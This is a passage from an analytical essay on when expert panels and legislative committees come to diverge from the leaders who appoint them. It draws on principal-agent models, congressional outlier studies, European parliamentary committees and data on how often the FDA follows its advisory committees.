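An expert gains from studying a question only when the leader fails to find her own answer. The more often she finds one and overrules him, the less he gains from studying and the less work he does, even if she is right every time.

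Suppose the costs of study make the engineers' chance of finding the answer equal to the minister's chance of not finding it. If she finds her own answer half the time, the engineers also find theirs half the time and get their way in 25% of cases. If she steps back and finds hers only 20% of the time, they find theirs 80% of the time and get their way in 64% of cases. Stepping back raises her expected benefit from 73% to 78% of the maximum when α is 0.9, but lowers it from 63% to 52% when α is 0.5. These figures don't include the time she saves by stepping back.

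This result applies when a principal second-guesses the experts' conclusions. Aghion and Tirole contrast this with checks on conduct, such as a search for embezzlement, where both sides know in advance what counts as wrongdoing. More checks of that kind improve behavior. A minister could therefore check engineers for conflicts of interest without discouraging them from studying the tunnel.

Advisers gain real authority when their principal is overloaded or has to decide quickly. Aghion and Tirole argue that a company's managers benefit from taking on more subordinates than they can properly supervise, because the subordinates can then be confident that the managers will not interfere. A leader with many subordinates may give them the same confidence by having a reputation for intervening only on important matters.

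Disagreement can also make an expert more secretive. In the model, a subordinate withholds information that would help the principal investigate unless β is greater than e. If the engineers expect to gain little from the minister's favourite option, they do better by keeping her uninformed. This is one reason to expect the official secrecy Weber described to be worse where aims differ, just as advice becomes vaguer in the cheap-talk model.

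The model assumes a difference in aims and explains how one that once had little effect can start to shape decisions. As members of a permanent panel become more expert, a minister who is no better informed than before will approve more of their proposals. That gives people who care about the subject more reason to join the panel and keep learning.

Aghion and Tirole illustrated their argument with the histories of large companies but did not test it. They warned that real authority is hard to measure. For example, counting how often a leader overrules the experts is misleading because experts may not propose what they expect the leader to reject.

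### Shared identity

Selection and investment can change a body without changing its members' preferences, but membership may also change the members themselves. The sociologist Philip Selznick held that an organisation starts as a tool for a particular job and can become something its members value for its own sake. Scott (1987), in *The Adolescence of Institutional Theory*, quotes his definition: to institutionalise is "to infuse with value beyond the technical requirements of the task at hand". Selznick wrote that this happens when people become attached to an organisation "as persons rather than as technicians".

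Members of an expert panel develop a corporate identity, a sense of belonging to a body with its own standards and a reputation to protect. A principal may see the panel as a way to get advice and be willing to abolish or reorganise it when the need changes. Members who value the panel for itself will resist, and may see a request to bend its rules as an attack on it.

Scott criticised Selznick for describing this process without explaining how people acquire the values. The sociologists Peter Berger and Thomas Luckmann, whose theory Scott also reviews, offer a partial answer. They argue that people repeat an action, agree on what it means, and come to treat it as a fact that exists independently of them. Suppose one unreliable early report leads a tunnel panel to order a second inspection whenever it finds a crack. After a few years, this is standard practice. New members learn the rule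 but not the reason for it, and they see a minister who wants to skip the inspection as asking them to lower their standards.

Laboratory experiments by the sociologist Lynne Zucker support part of this account. Scott reports that people were much more likely to go along with someone else's requirements if they believed that person held a position in an organisation. The experiments show how an office can make people more likely to follow a rule, but not how people become attached to a committee over many years.

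Better evidence on committees comes from the European Union's Committee of Permanent Representatives (COREPER), made up of national officials who prepare the meetings of government ministers. For *The Janus Face of Brussels*, Lewis (2005) interviewed participants and studied their negotiations over a controversial law on citizenship. He found that members followed shared rules about which arguments were legitimate and how to reach decisions. They kept their national loyalties but also gained what he called "an expanded conception of the self".

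Members can therefore become loyal to a committee while remaining loyal to the government that sent them. Whether they then diverge from that government depends on the committee's shared standards. Lewis (2000) described COREPER's style as one of deep trust, compromise and a reflex towards consensus. Those habits may lead members to give up more than their governments would like, but they could also make a panel reluctant to confront anyone. A safety panel that prided itself on never approving an untested design would behave very differently.

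According to *The Janus Face of Brussels*, COREPER's members developed this common outlook partly because they did a great deal of intense work together and domestic politics did not intrude much on it. A panel that meets twice a year does not have that workload, and many such panels are also less insulated from their principals. Selznick also thought that bodies with specific goals and specialised technical work were less likely to become institutions in his sense, which is a reason to expect a weaker identity on a panel with one narrow question than on a committee with a broad mission.

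### Outside reputation

A body that has its own aims still needs a way to make the leaders it serves take them seriously. In 1905 Gifford Pinchot, the chief forester in the US Department of Agriculture, wanted Congress to transfer the national forest reserves from the Department of the Interior to his own department. Joseph Cannon, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, had denounced the plan two years earlier. Pinchot won over Cannon's colleagues with help from scientists, the press, women's clubs, conservation groups and western ranchers. After the transfer, he charged loggers, miners and ranchers fees that the law did not mention.

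Carpenter (2001), in *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy*, uses this case to explain how government agencies gain independence from elected politicians. He defines bureaucratic autonomy as officials doing what they want and politicians deferring to them despite preferring something else. To gain it, an agency needs a reputation for doing something valuable that nobody else can do, and support from varied groups that no single party controls.

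These conditions build on each other. An agency first develops ability, often through small experimental programmes. Outsiders come to rely on its work, and its officials unite these supporters behind a larger plan. Politicians who oppose the plan then have to argue against a trusted expert and many of their own voters. In 1906 Harvey Wiley, the Agriculture Department's chief chemist, won a national food and drug law after a 20-year campaign backed by more than 100 organisations. Those supporters later defeated attempts to restrict the department's activities.

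Formal powers alone did not give an agency autonomy. The Interior Department controlled vast areas of public land and paid pensions to Civil War veterans in every state, yet Carpenter considers it perhaps the weakest agency of the period. From 1902 it had more than $100 million to develop dry land in the West, but it wasted the money, and Congress imposed outside reviews and tight control of its budget. The Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated the railways, was formally independent but had little autonomy in practice. In 1920 Congress told it to plan railway mergers across the country, and every year from 1926 to 1928 the commission asked Congress to take the job away.

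These cases also show that job security is only part of the explanation. The United States began to replace political patronage with appointment on merit in 1883, but Carpenter found that this reform did not by itself make agencies independent. Politicians still chose the people at the top, and courts and detailed laws could restrict what an agency did. This is consistent with Gailmard and Patty's argument that tenure must come with discretion. In their model, however, the legislature grants discretion because it benefits from doing so, while the officials Carpenter studied obtained some of theirs by making it politically damaging to refuse them.

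Carpenter compared three departments, using more than 50,000 pages of documents and data on over 7,000 civil servants. The comparison makes it unlikely that size, rural support or formal powers explain the difference, but three departments are too few to rule out other explanations. It is also hard to tell whether Congress deferred to a department or agreed with it. Congress approved the transfer of the forests despite Cannon's opposition, but many members may have come to want it.

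The same problem affects the history of free mail delivery to farms, one of the main policies that Carpenter credits to postal officials. Members of Congress had good reason to want new delivery routes for their voters. In *The Political Foundations of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001), a reply to a critic, Carpenter argued that the officials had created much of the demand. The programme grew rapidly only after 1898, when the officials told farmers to petition for routes. But he also wrote that spending hardly rose from 1908 to 1912 because Republicans already had all the routes they wanted. If so, Congress still decided the programme's size.

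A small advisory panel has fewer ways to build a reputation. Pinchot's bureau posted more than nine million circulars a year, while many panels have no publicity staff and some may not publish at all. But panel members have reputations in their own professions. An engineer who approves an unsafe tunnel may lose the respect of other engineers, which is a reason to object even when the minister would prefer silence.

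### When members grow closer to their principal

A body may also become more obedient over time. A principal who controls reappointment can reverse the sorting in Gailmard and Patty's model. Suppose the ten-member committee again has five zealots and five slackers, and all of them want to stay because the work is part-time. If the minister reappoints four of the slackers but only two of the zealots, and half of the four newcomers are zealots, the committee will have four zealots instead of five. It will be more agreeable to the minister even though no member has changed their views.

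The drawback is that members who expect to lose their seats will not spend years learning how the ministry works, so the minister may get agreement from people who know less. In the tunnel example, a zealot would study only with at least an 80% chance of staying, but here the chance is 40%. Cameron and colleagues reach a similar result about political interference. In their model, an appointee who builds the capacity to independently review staff proposals gains control, but employees learn less and put less effort into developing policy.

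Members may also want something only the principal can give them, such as the promotion that Canadian committee chairs hoped for. Aghion and Tirole mention recruitment, training and career design as ways to bring a subordinate's interests closer to the principal's. In a version of their model with performance pay, a large enough reward makes the agent always recommend the principal's favourite project. Such a reward would work badly for an advisory panel, because a minister who paid for welcome advice would learn nothing from it.

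The principal can change too. Gailmard (2001) argues in *Expertise, Subversion, and Bureaucratic Discretion* that a legislature whose aims differ from an official's will do more of its own investigating and delegate less. Aghion and Tirole note that principals may get better at monitoring as they gain experience. A minister who has supervised ten tunnels may no longer need to take the engineers' word, and the panel would then lose some of its real authority even if its views stayed the same.

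Some convergence is harmless or even useful. Members who have worked with a ministry for years may learn why it cannot take every precaution, and change their advice accordingly. This can look the same as deference from outside, especially if members keep quiet about proposals they expect to lose.

Political appointees do not always obey the politicians who appoint them. In the 1910s nearly all the bureau chiefs in the US Department of Agriculture were political appointees, but they were also long-serving specialists, and two-thirds had graduate degrees. According to American Affairs, appointees in these bureaus served for decades under both parties. They had little formal protection, but politicians apparently saw some advantage in leaving them alone. In Gailmard and Patty's terms, ρ was high in practice, which is what matters to someone deciding whether to become an expert.

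The direction a body takes is therefore likely to depend on conditions such as these:

| Condition | Favours a separate agenda | Favours agreement with the principal |
|---|---|---|
| Reappointment | Members expect to stay even if they object | The principal replaces members who object |
| Career hopes | Members care most about standing in their profession | Members hope for a post or promotion from the principal |
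| Knowledge | The principal depends on what members have learned | The principal has other experts or learns the subject |
| Working life | Members meet often and away from daily politics | Members meet rarely or work closely with the principal's staff |
| Outside support | Varied groups rely on the body's work | The principal is its only audience |

The evidence for these conditions is uneven. It comes mainly from formal models for the first three, from one European committee for the fourth, and from three American departments for the fifth. The conditions can also conflict, as when a respected scientist with a secure seat hopes to become the minister's chief adviser.

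A permanent body's members may change often. If they change every two years, few will stay long enough to make becoming an expert on its work worth the effort, and the principal can replace most of the panel within a single term of office. The body's procedures, published record and perhaps its staff will outlast them. New members may still adopt its standards, but the people who know its work best could be the secretaries who prepare the members' papers.

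## Do legislative committees diverge from those who create them?

Legislatures offer unusually good evidence about divergence because many of their committees last for decades and their members vote in public. But a legislative committee can have three principals. The chamber creates it and receives its reports, and party leaders often choose its members. In parliamentary systems, where the government needs the chamber's support to survive, ministers also expect the committee to help pass their bills.

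A committee that opposes one of these principals may be serving another. Suppose two parties govern together and the first holds the transport ministry. If the second party's leader thinks the minister's tunnel bill favours the first party's voters, the second party's members on the transport committee might follow their leader and rewrite the bill, diverging from the government.

The Appropriations Committees of the United States Congress decide much of federal spending. The political scientist Richard Fenno interviewed more than 170 members and staff about them. According to Evans's *Congressional Committees* (2011), Fenno found that the committees' members in the 1960s believed in austerity and saw cutting the executive's budget requests as part of their job. They also cared about their committee's prestige and autonomy, so they had something like a corporate identity. Yet the full House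 and Senate usually accepted their recommendations, so the chambers had little reason to regard the committees as opponents, though a government department could reasonably have done so.

### Measuring what members want

Most American researchers on this subject ask whether committee members are preference outliers, and they infer members' views from their votes. Interest groups such as the League of Conservation Voters score every member of Congress by how often they sided with the group on votes it considers important. Another common measure, DW-NOMINATE, uses every recorded vote to place members on a scale from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

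Both kinds of score can mislead. A member with a moderate overall record may have extreme views on farm subsidies, and an interest group's score may be based on only 20 votes. Neither score measures what a committee recommended. Outliers have a motive to diverge from the chamber, but they may still propose what the chamber wants because they expect to lose the vote otherwise.

A committee can also look unusual by chance. Suppose members' scores have a standard deviation (a measure of how widely they vary) of 30 points, and a lottery picks 40 of them for a committee. The committee's average will differ from the chamber's by nine or more points about one time in 20. Researchers usually call a difference significant only if chance would produce it less than one time in 20, so they would probably miss a real difference of five or six points.

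### Are committees full of outliers?

In 1988 Barry Weingast and William Marshall argued that committees ought to consist of outliers. Members of Congress want benefits for their own districts and have to trade votes to get them. Suppose one group wants dams and another wants a regulation that protects its voters. They agree to support each other, but once the dams exist, the first group could vote to repeal the regulation. Committees can prevent this if each controls which bills on its subject reach a vote, because the second group can sit on the committee responsible for the regulation and block any repeal.

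In what Evans calls the distributive theory of Congress, members seek seats on the committees that matter most to their districts, and other members let them have those seats in return for similar control elsewhere. Under this theory, the chamber knowingly gives power to people who want something different from the majority and accepts the resulting divergence as part of the trade.

Weingast and Marshall's figures for the House of Representatives in 1978 seemed to support their argument. The American Security Council, which favoured a strong defence, gave members of the Armed Services Committee an average of 77 points out of 100 and other members 59. But the political scientist Tim Groseclose could not reproduce their statistical results and concluded that they had run the tests incorrectly.

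In *Are Congressional Committees Composed of Preference Outliers?*, Krehbiel (1990) reached the opposite conclusion using interest-group ratings from four Congresses (1979 to 1986). With few exceptions, he could not confidently rule out that a committee and its chamber had the same preferences. He thought this fitted theories in which a chamber uses committees to gather information, such as the one he had developed with Gilligan. But failing to find a difference is weaker evidence than showing that there is none, especially with groups as small as committees.

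Groseclose devised a test that makes fewer assumptions. He had a computer fill each of ten committees with randomly chosen members of the 1985 House, 20,000 times, and recorded the median score each time. He called a real committee an outlier if fewer than 5% of its random versions had a median at least as far from the House's.

Espino and Franz (2003), in *Re-Testing Committee Composition Hypotheses for the U.S. Congress*, repeated this test and objected that the lottery was too random. The majority party always controls the real committees, but in their own trial with the 1985 House, the minority party controlled 12% of the random ones. They therefore ran the test again with each committee's actual ratio of Democrats to Republicans. These are six of their 21 comparisons:

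| Committee | Source of ratings | Random committees at least as extreme | Same, with the actual party ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armed Services | American Security Council | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| Appropriations | US Chamber of Commerce | 2% | 1% |
| Education and Labor | AFL-CIO (trade unions) | 8% | 3% |
| Foreign Affairs | American Security Council | 7% | 4% |
| Agriculture | National Farmers Union | 29% | 32% |
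| Interior | League of Conservation Voters | 54% | 70% |

In the simple lottery, two of the 21 comparisons met the 5% standard, when chance alone would produce about one. With the actual party ratios, four met it, all of them in the table. Espino and Franz concluded that the evidence does not support the idea that committees are generally outliers. That seems right for committees as a whole, but chance is a poor explanation for the Armed Services result.

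The result for Agriculture is surprising because its members came disproportionately from farming districts. Evans describes earlier research by Charles Jones that may explain it. The committee's Democrats tended to represent areas that grew cotton, rice and tobacco, while most of its Republicans came from areas that grew wheat, corn and small grains. The two groups disagreed about farm policy, so the committee's median could be typical of the House even if all its members wanted more money for farmers than the rest of the House did.

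The Interior Committee was also divided on conservation votes. Its Democrats and Republicans were both unusually far from the centre compared with their parties in the House. Only 0.3% of random groups of Democrats and 2% of random groups of Republicans were as extreme. The two sides roughly cancelled out, so the committee's median did not reveal the division. A committee like this might disagree bitterly and still recommend something close to what the House wanted. This pattern was uncommon, however, and Groseclose found little general evidence that each party fills its committee seats with extremists.

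These tests count almost as strongly against Krehbiel's theory. If a chamber wants committees it can trust, it should choose members who represent it better than a random draw would. Groseclose tested this prediction too, and when Espino and Franz repeated the test, only one of the 21 comparisons showed a committee unusually close to the House at the 5% level. Most committees looked like random samples of the chamber, which neither theory had predicted.

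Whether a committee is an outlier can also change over time. Espino and Franz made eight comparisons for the House of 1997, after the Republicans had won control. The only significant one was for the Resources Committee, the successor to Interior, on conservation votes. Fewer than 1% of random committees were as extreme as Resources, while more than half had been as extreme as Interior in 1985.

Researchers using different ratings and tests have continued to reach conflicting results, a problem examined in *The Effects of Measurement and Methods Decisions on Committee Preference Outlier Results* (2008). Evidence from outside Congress tends to support Krehbiel. *Outlying committees in the statehouse* (2000) reports that outliers were rare in the lower houses of 12 American states, especially on important control committees.

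### Does a seat change what members do?

Even if committee members start out with ordinary views, their work on the committee may later lead them to differ from other legislators. This effect is hard to measure because members usually ask for their seats. For example, members of the Agriculture Committee who propose many farm bills may have been interested in farming before they joined.

To separate the two explanations, the political scientist Kris Miler compared the committees that new House members requested with the ones they received. She followed four groups of newcomers through their first four terms between 1987 and 2000. A third received committees they had not asked for.

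In their first term, members who had requested their seats sponsored more bills on the committee's subject than members who had not. After that, the others caught up, although the House remained more likely to pass bills from members who had requested their seats. Committee members were twice as active on the subject as colleagues who had shown an interest in it but had no seat.

This finding qualifies Gailmard and Patty's argument that only people who care about policy will invest in it. Miler points out that a committee seat makes it easier to get involved because it brings staff, resources and special rights, such as holding hearings. A member with no particular interest in transport may decide the subject is worth working on once the committee's staff can do much of the research.

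Miler counted bills and did not measure whether members' opinions moved away from those of the House. Her results therefore show that a committee can create specialists, but not that it gives them a separate agenda. She also argues that assigning members to committees they did not request could keep the benefits of specialisation while reducing the bias from letting them choose. Her evidence supports the claim about specialisation better than the claim about bias, because party leaders did not assign the unrequested seats at random.

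### Do leaders choose committees for what they can learn?

Hirsch and Shotts, among others, argued that a principal may sometimes want a biased committee. Ambrus, Sándor and You (2012), in *Testing an Informational Theory of Legislation*, looked for evidence of this in the House. In their model, a bill's sponsor knows things that the committee and chamber do not. If the sponsor's bias is small, the chamber should limit amendments and send the bill to a committee with the same bias, which will get an honest account from the sponsor. If the bias is larger, the chamber should choose a committee whose position is between its own and the sponsor's. If the bias is very large, the chamber should allow amendments and choose a committee biased in the opposite direction from the sponsor.

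The data covered 541 bills that reached a final vote between 2001 and 2011. The researchers used the chair's DW-NOMINATE score to represent the committee and the majority leader's to represent the chamber. They measured sponsor bias as the distance between the sponsor's score and the majority leader's.

Most committees have the same members throughout a two-year Congress, so leaders cannot design a new one for each bill. But when a bill falls within several committees' fields, leaders have some choice over which one takes the lead. Ambrus and colleagues found 175 such bills, with an average of just over three possible committees each. The committee whose chair was closest to the sponsor took the lead on 128 of them (73%). Random choice would have picked that committee about a third of the time.

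This fits the model, but there is a simpler explanation. A conservative member may write a bill on a subject that belongs mainly to a committee with a conservative chair. House officials recommend where bills should go based on their content, so the sponsor and chair could match without anyone thinking about the sponsor's honesty.

The results on amendments were weaker. As sponsors' bias rose from zero to 0.45, the estimated chance of a restrictive rule fell from more than 90% to about 60%, as the model predicts. This relationship was no longer statistically significant after the researchers controlled for differences between committees and between Congresses. It also disappeared when they used the Speaker's score instead of the majority leader's, or a different set of ratings. Their "closed" category included several rules that limit amendments without banning them.

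They also use the majority leader to represent the chamber, and a finding of divergence depends heavily on who is chosen as the principal. From 2003 to 2005, Majority Leader Tom DeLay scored 0.59, while the chair of the Science Committee, also a Republican, scored 0.09. The chair was far from the party leadership but close to the middle of the scale, and perhaps closer than DeLay to the typical member of the House.

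### How congressional committees gained and lost independence

At the start of the 20th century, House leaders had considerable freedom to choose committee chairs. Evans summarises late-1960s research by Nelson Polsby and his colleagues, which found that leaders fairly often passed over a committee's most senior member without giving that person anything in return. This became less common after members revolted against Speaker Joseph Cannon. After a reorganisation in 1946, the chair went almost automatically to the majority party's longest-serving member on the committee.

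Polsby saw the rise of seniority as part of the House's institutionalisation, in which impersonal rules replaced leaders' discretion. Seniority gave members secure tenure, which makes expertise worth acquiring in Gailmard and Patty's model.

Secure chairs did not always use their independence to oppose the chamber. Wilbur Mills, who led the tax-writing Ways and Means Committee in the 1960s, was widely thought to be the most powerful chair in Congress. John Manley found that Mills relied more on persuasion and a reputation for fairness than on formal powers. He paid close attention to what the committee's members wanted and what the House would accept. Colleagues accepted his influence because he rarely asked for something they would refuse. It is therefore difficult to tell from the committee's record how independent he was.

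By the 1970s, the Democratic majority had become more united and more liberal, and many of its members resented older chairs who did not share their views. In 1973 House Democrats opened up the selection of chairs and gave subcommittees more protection from the chairs. The next year they gave a party body the power to assign Democrats to committees, and soon afterwards they removed three senior chairs, showing that long experience no longer protected a chair who had lost the party's support.

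Evans connects these changes with the growing division between the parties. When a majority party is divided internally, its members prefer to leave power with committees, because leaders with much control over the agenda might use it against them. When the party agrees on most issues, members have less to fear from strong leaders, and committees have less freedom even if they have as much expertise as before.

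The share of House rules restricting amendments rose over the same period, from 16% in 1975–76 to 45% in 1985–86, according to figures cited by Ambrus and colleagues. In Gilligan and Krehbiel's theory, such restrictions reward a committee for its work. But by the 1970s party leaders controlled the committee that wrote the rules, and they could use the same restrictions to protect a bill they had negotiated themselves. A closed rule is therefore not good evidence that the chamber is deferring to a committee.

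By the 21st century, committees had lost many of the procedures that once made them powerful. Curry (2019) describes in *Knowledge, Expertise, and Committee Power in the Contemporary Congress* how major bills often skip hearings and line-by-line committee review because members negotiate them in private. Committees can no longer count on blocking a bill, controlling its first draft or revising it in talks between the House and Senate.

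Curry argues that committees still have influence because other members need their knowledge. Most members have little time or staff and know little about most subjects. He interviewed 15 congressional staff members and collected data on more than 2,100 amendments that the House considered between 2005 and 2008. Other members became more likely to vote for an amendment when a committee's leaders supported it, and against it when the leaders opposed it. The effect was strongest within the leaders' own party.

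This is real authority in Aghion and Tirole's sense, because members remain free to vote as they like but often follow people who know more. Some of the agreement may have other causes, however, since members of the same party often share views and respond to the same pressures. They may also infer from a committee leader's vote what the party wants, as well as whether an amendment is good. Curry also thinks that influence based on knowledge benefits senior members and committee staff more than ordinary committee members, who know less.

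### How parties monitor their own specialists

Parties in most parliamentary systems control their members much more than American parties do. A committee member who ignores the party may lose the seat and any hope of promotion. But parties still need specialists, because their leaders cannot master every bill. For *Parliamentary committees in a party-centred context*, Mickler (2017) interviewed members of the German Bundestag and the Dutch and Irish lower houses about how their parties manage this.

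German and Dutch parties make each specialist responsible for particular subjects. The specialist speaks for the party on these subjects in committee, in the full chamber and in the media. Colleagues respect this division. One German member told Mickler that "total chaos would break loose" if someone proposed a motion on another member's subject without asking.

The specialist drafts the party's position with little interference, but must take account of what the party has already agreed. For a governing party, the coalition agreement, the written bargain between the parties in government, comes first. Next come the election manifesto, the party's statement of principles and its past positions. These documents often leave the details open. Members told Mickler that they also check their drafts against these documents for protection, since colleagues find it harder to reject a position based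 on something they have all endorsed.

A working group of colleagues who deal with the same or related subjects then discusses the draft before the specialist presents it in committee as the party's view. The two largest German parties had one such group for every committee, while the smaller ones combined several subjects in each group. Members said their colleagues took these discussions seriously and that conflicts occurred. Party leaders can also take over any issue, and they do so mostly when it is politically sensitive or affects the core of a coalition agreement.

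In the tunnel example, the minister could ask the engineers for their reasons but might have nobody to judge those reasons. This arrangement addresses that problem because the working group's members know enough to question a colleague's reasons and share the party's broad aims. Leaders intervene only in certain cases, which in Aghion and Tirole's model would preserve the specialists' incentive to work.

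Party staff help keep positions consistent. According to Mickler, many policy advisers have worked on their subject longer than the elected member they assist and know the party's earlier positions on it. Committee staff in Congress strengthen the committee, whereas experienced party staff in Germany and the Netherlands help the party keep control.

Irish parties monitored their specialists less closely, with the exception of Fine Gael, then the largest party. They may have had less need to. Mickler reports that members of Labour, Fianna Fáil and Sinn Féin said their leaders basically decided who sat on which committee, and that they themselves had never stated a preference. Irish committees also had less influence over laws, as this comparison shows:

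| Parliament | What committees do with a bill | How parties monitor members |
|---|---|---|
| German Bundestag | Recommend changes, on which the full chamber relies heavily | Working groups discuss positions in advance, and leaders can take over |
| Dutch lower house | Usually comment in writing, with debate and amendments in the full chamber | Much the same as in Germany |
| Irish Dáil | Debate it line by line, but the minister decides which amendments to accept | Less formal, except in Fine Gael |

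Irish committees were also less permanent. The prime minister can rearrange government departments after an election, and the committees change to match. There were 22 committees for 166 members from 2007 to 2011. After criticism during the election campaign, the new government cut the number, and the remaining committees covered broader and sometimes unrelated subjects. One dealt with jobs, social protection and education. Members had little chance to build the expertise that a senior American chair had.

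Mickler's account depends on what members said about their own work, and some may have exaggerated their independence or loyalty. But German and Dutch members described many of the same documents and procedures, which makes the account's general claims more credible.

### Why would a government allow strong committees?

Lanny Martin and Georg Vanberg have suggested that coalition governments have a use for strong committees even when parties control their members this closely. Coalition partners govern together but compete at the next election, so each worries that the other's ministers will ignore their bargain. A committee that can question ministers and revise bills lets each party check on its partner, as in the example of the tunnel bill.

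In *Committee autonomy in parliamentary systems*, Mickler (2017) tested this idea and seven others with data on 30 legislatures in 2013. He measured autonomy by how far the formal rules let committees run their own affairs. Committees tended to have more autonomy in countries where coalition governments were common and parliament had a heavy workload. The link with workload suggests that chambers also delegate because they cannot handle everything themselves. Mickler cites earlier research, including Polsby's, that linked growing demand for legislation to stronger committees in the United States.

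These results mean that a committee with strong formal powers may still be quite dependent on its parties. When it forcefully opposes a minister, it may be because a coalition partner wants it to.

Spain shows even more clearly that formal powers are not enough to make a committee independent. The permanent legislative committees of its lower house can pass laws without sending them back to the full chamber. *Profesionalización sin especialización o una elite parlamentaria amateur* (Camacho and Oñate, 2013) examined who sat on them from 2000 to 2011. After the 2004 election, only 25% of committee members had belonged to the same committee at the end of the previous term. After the 2008 election, which changed the balance between the parties much less, the figure was only 33%.

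Elections explain part of this turnover, since more than 40% of the chamber's members were new each time. But committees also changed between elections. Only 56% of members stayed on a committee for the whole 2000–2004 term, rising to 63% and 73% in the following terms. Even chairs had little experience. None of the 16 chairs who took office after the 2004 election had chaired the same committee at the end of the previous term, and after 2008 only nine of 19 had.

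Camacho and Oñate conclude that Spanish committee members can be veteran politicians but amateurs in their committees' subjects. Party leaders control their careers, and knowledge of one subject seems to have little value. Gailmard and Patty's model would predict this lack of expertise among people who cannot count on staying in their posts. But Camacho and Oñate measured how long members stayed, not how often they disagreed with their leaders, so the study shows only that one condition for an independent committee was missing.

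### Which features go with independence?

Long tenure has the clearest connection with independence. American committees were most autonomous when seniority protected their chairs, and Spanish committees had neither stable membership nor much freedom from party leaders. But long tenure may be a result of independence as well as a cause, because leaders who do not need to control a committee have little reason to replace its members.

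Staff can make a committee more independent or less so, depending on whom they work for. Committee staff in Congress give senior members knowledge that other politicians lack, while a party's own advisers help the party question its specialists. Miler's findings on reluctant committee members suggest that resources can create expertise even in members with little interest, but she did not separate the effect of staff from that of the committee's other advantages.

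Elected chairs answer to whoever votes, so elections do not necessarily free them from leaders. Chairs who relied on seniority had been accountable to hardly anyone, but when House Democrats removed three chairs in the 1970s, they made the others more dependent on their party colleagues. A vote by the whole chamber could have a different effect, because candidates would have reason to seek support from several parties.

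Party control of seats is associated with weaker independence in Ireland and Spain. Parties also control seats in Germany and the Netherlands, but specialists there have a great deal of freedom at first and less as a decision approaches. The difference may lie in what happens after appointment, since a party that can review a specialist's work does not have to rely on choosing someone obedient. Evidence from three countries and a set of interviews is too limited to establish this, particularly as the countries also differ in the size of their parliaments and the powers of their committees.

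The comparison of 30 legislatures is broader but has a similar weakness. Mickler acknowledges that it can show correlation but not cause, because it describes committees at a single time and the institutions change slowly. For example, countries with many parties may have both coalition governments and a tradition of sharing power with the opposition, and that tradition, rather than coalition government, could explain their strong committees.

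Studying one legislature over time removes some of these differences but introduces others. American committee chairs lost their security while the parties were becoming more divided, many new members were arriving and the number of interest groups was growing. Any of these changes could have weakened committees. A better test would assign long and short terms on similar committees by lottery and compare the committees' recommendations with what the chamber, the party leaders and the government each wanted.

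## What do governments do when their expert panels disagree?

A minister usually has much more power over a panel of outside experts than party leaders have over a committee of elected politicians. In the United States, according to Doherty's *Seeking Experts or Agents of Control* (2013), a federal panel's recommendations have no legal force unless Congress or the president decides otherwise. Most panels expire after two years unless someone renews them, and a new department head can renew, re-staff or close those a predecessor set up. In the decade before Doherty wrote, about 1,000 panels were operating at any time, with about 70,000 members from outside government.

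Doherty studied panels of technical experts that agency heads created or renewed between 2001 and 2011. Her data suggested that the agency heads mainly wanted knowledge, rather than a check on career staff whose politics differed from their own. A panel can give staff information that would take them a long time to find, or review their work in public, which gives them a stronger reason to research carefully.

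A leader who wants a panel for its knowledge has good reason to follow its advice. An agency that agrees with its advisers rarely makes the news, so famous clashes are a poor guide to how often leaders follow expert advice.

### How often the FDA follows its advisers

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell new medicines. The FDA can ask a committee of outside specialists to vote on a drug, usually in public, but it does not have to follow the vote.

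*Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) examined 376 meetings at which committees voted on medical products between 2008 and 2015. The FDA went against the committee's recommendation 22% of the time. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) counted 409 meetings about prescription drugs from 2010 to 2021. Of the 298 votes that could be compared with the FDA's actions, 262 (88%) matched.

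Some of this agreement would have occurred by chance. Committees supported 71% of the new drugs in the comparison, and the FDA eventually approved 78%. If the FDA's decisions had been unrelated to the votes, they would still have matched about 62% of the time.

The studies seem to disagree about which side is stricter. Zhang and colleagues found that the FDA was the stricter side in 75% of disagreements. Daval and colleagues found that it was more likely to approve a new drug against advice than to refuse one its advisers supported. Their figures suggest that the difference is mostly a matter of timing:

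| Committee's vote on a new drug | FDA approved it within a year | FDA approved it by November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| For approval | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| Against approval | 8 of 66 (12%) | 20 of 60 (33%) |

(The second column leaves out eight votes that a later vote replaced.)

After one year there were 30 disagreements, and the FDA was stricter than its committees in 22 (73%), very close to the earlier study's figure. By November 2022 there were 25 disagreements, and the FDA was stricter in only five. It had since approved most of the drugs it had held back, along with some the committees had opposed.

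When the FDA approves a drug long after a negative committee vote, it may not be overruling the committee. Approval typically took 700 days after a negative vote, compared with 74 after a positive one, and new evidence may have appeared during the longer wait. But the FDA seldom asked the committee to reconsider, and only eight of the meetings included a second vote on the same question. In six of those cases, the committee switched from opposing the drug to supporting it, as one would expect if its original objection had been about the evidence.

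Safety decisions about products already on sale may follow a different pattern. Zhang and colleagues found that the FDA went against its advisers after 13 of 27 meetings on safety measures, according to *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree*, a report from RAPS, a society for regulatory specialists. In 12 of those cases, the FDA did not take the recommended measure within a year. It was therefore slower than its advisers both to approve new products and to restrict existing ones, which looks more like caution about any change than strictness. Daval and colleagues found much more agreement on drug safety (23 of 26 votes), but they allowed the FDA more time to act and did not include medical devices.

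A high rate of agreement does not prove that the advisers have influence. Daval and colleagues point out that advisers may predict what the FDA will do, or that the FDA may arrange a committee that favours the answer it wants. Zhang and colleagues found that the FDA was more likely to depart from the advice when the committee was divided. This could mean that a united committee is more persuasive, or that the committee and the FDA find the same cases easy.

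Agencies can also avoid disagreement by not asking their panels for advice. The number of FDA drug committee meetings fell from 50 in 2012 to 18 in 2021. Earlier research cited by Daval and colleagues found that the share of newly approved drugs that had gone to a committee fell from more than half in 2010 to 6% in 2021. Daval and colleagues suggest that the decline may also have innocent explanations, such as the cost of meetings and the disruption of the pandemic. But when the FDA authorised a third dose of the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine for the general population, it did not reconvene the committee that had declined to endorse this a few months earlier. The follow rate leaves out such cases, just as a count of overruled proposals leaves out proposals that experts never make.

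### Overruling the panel: aducanumab

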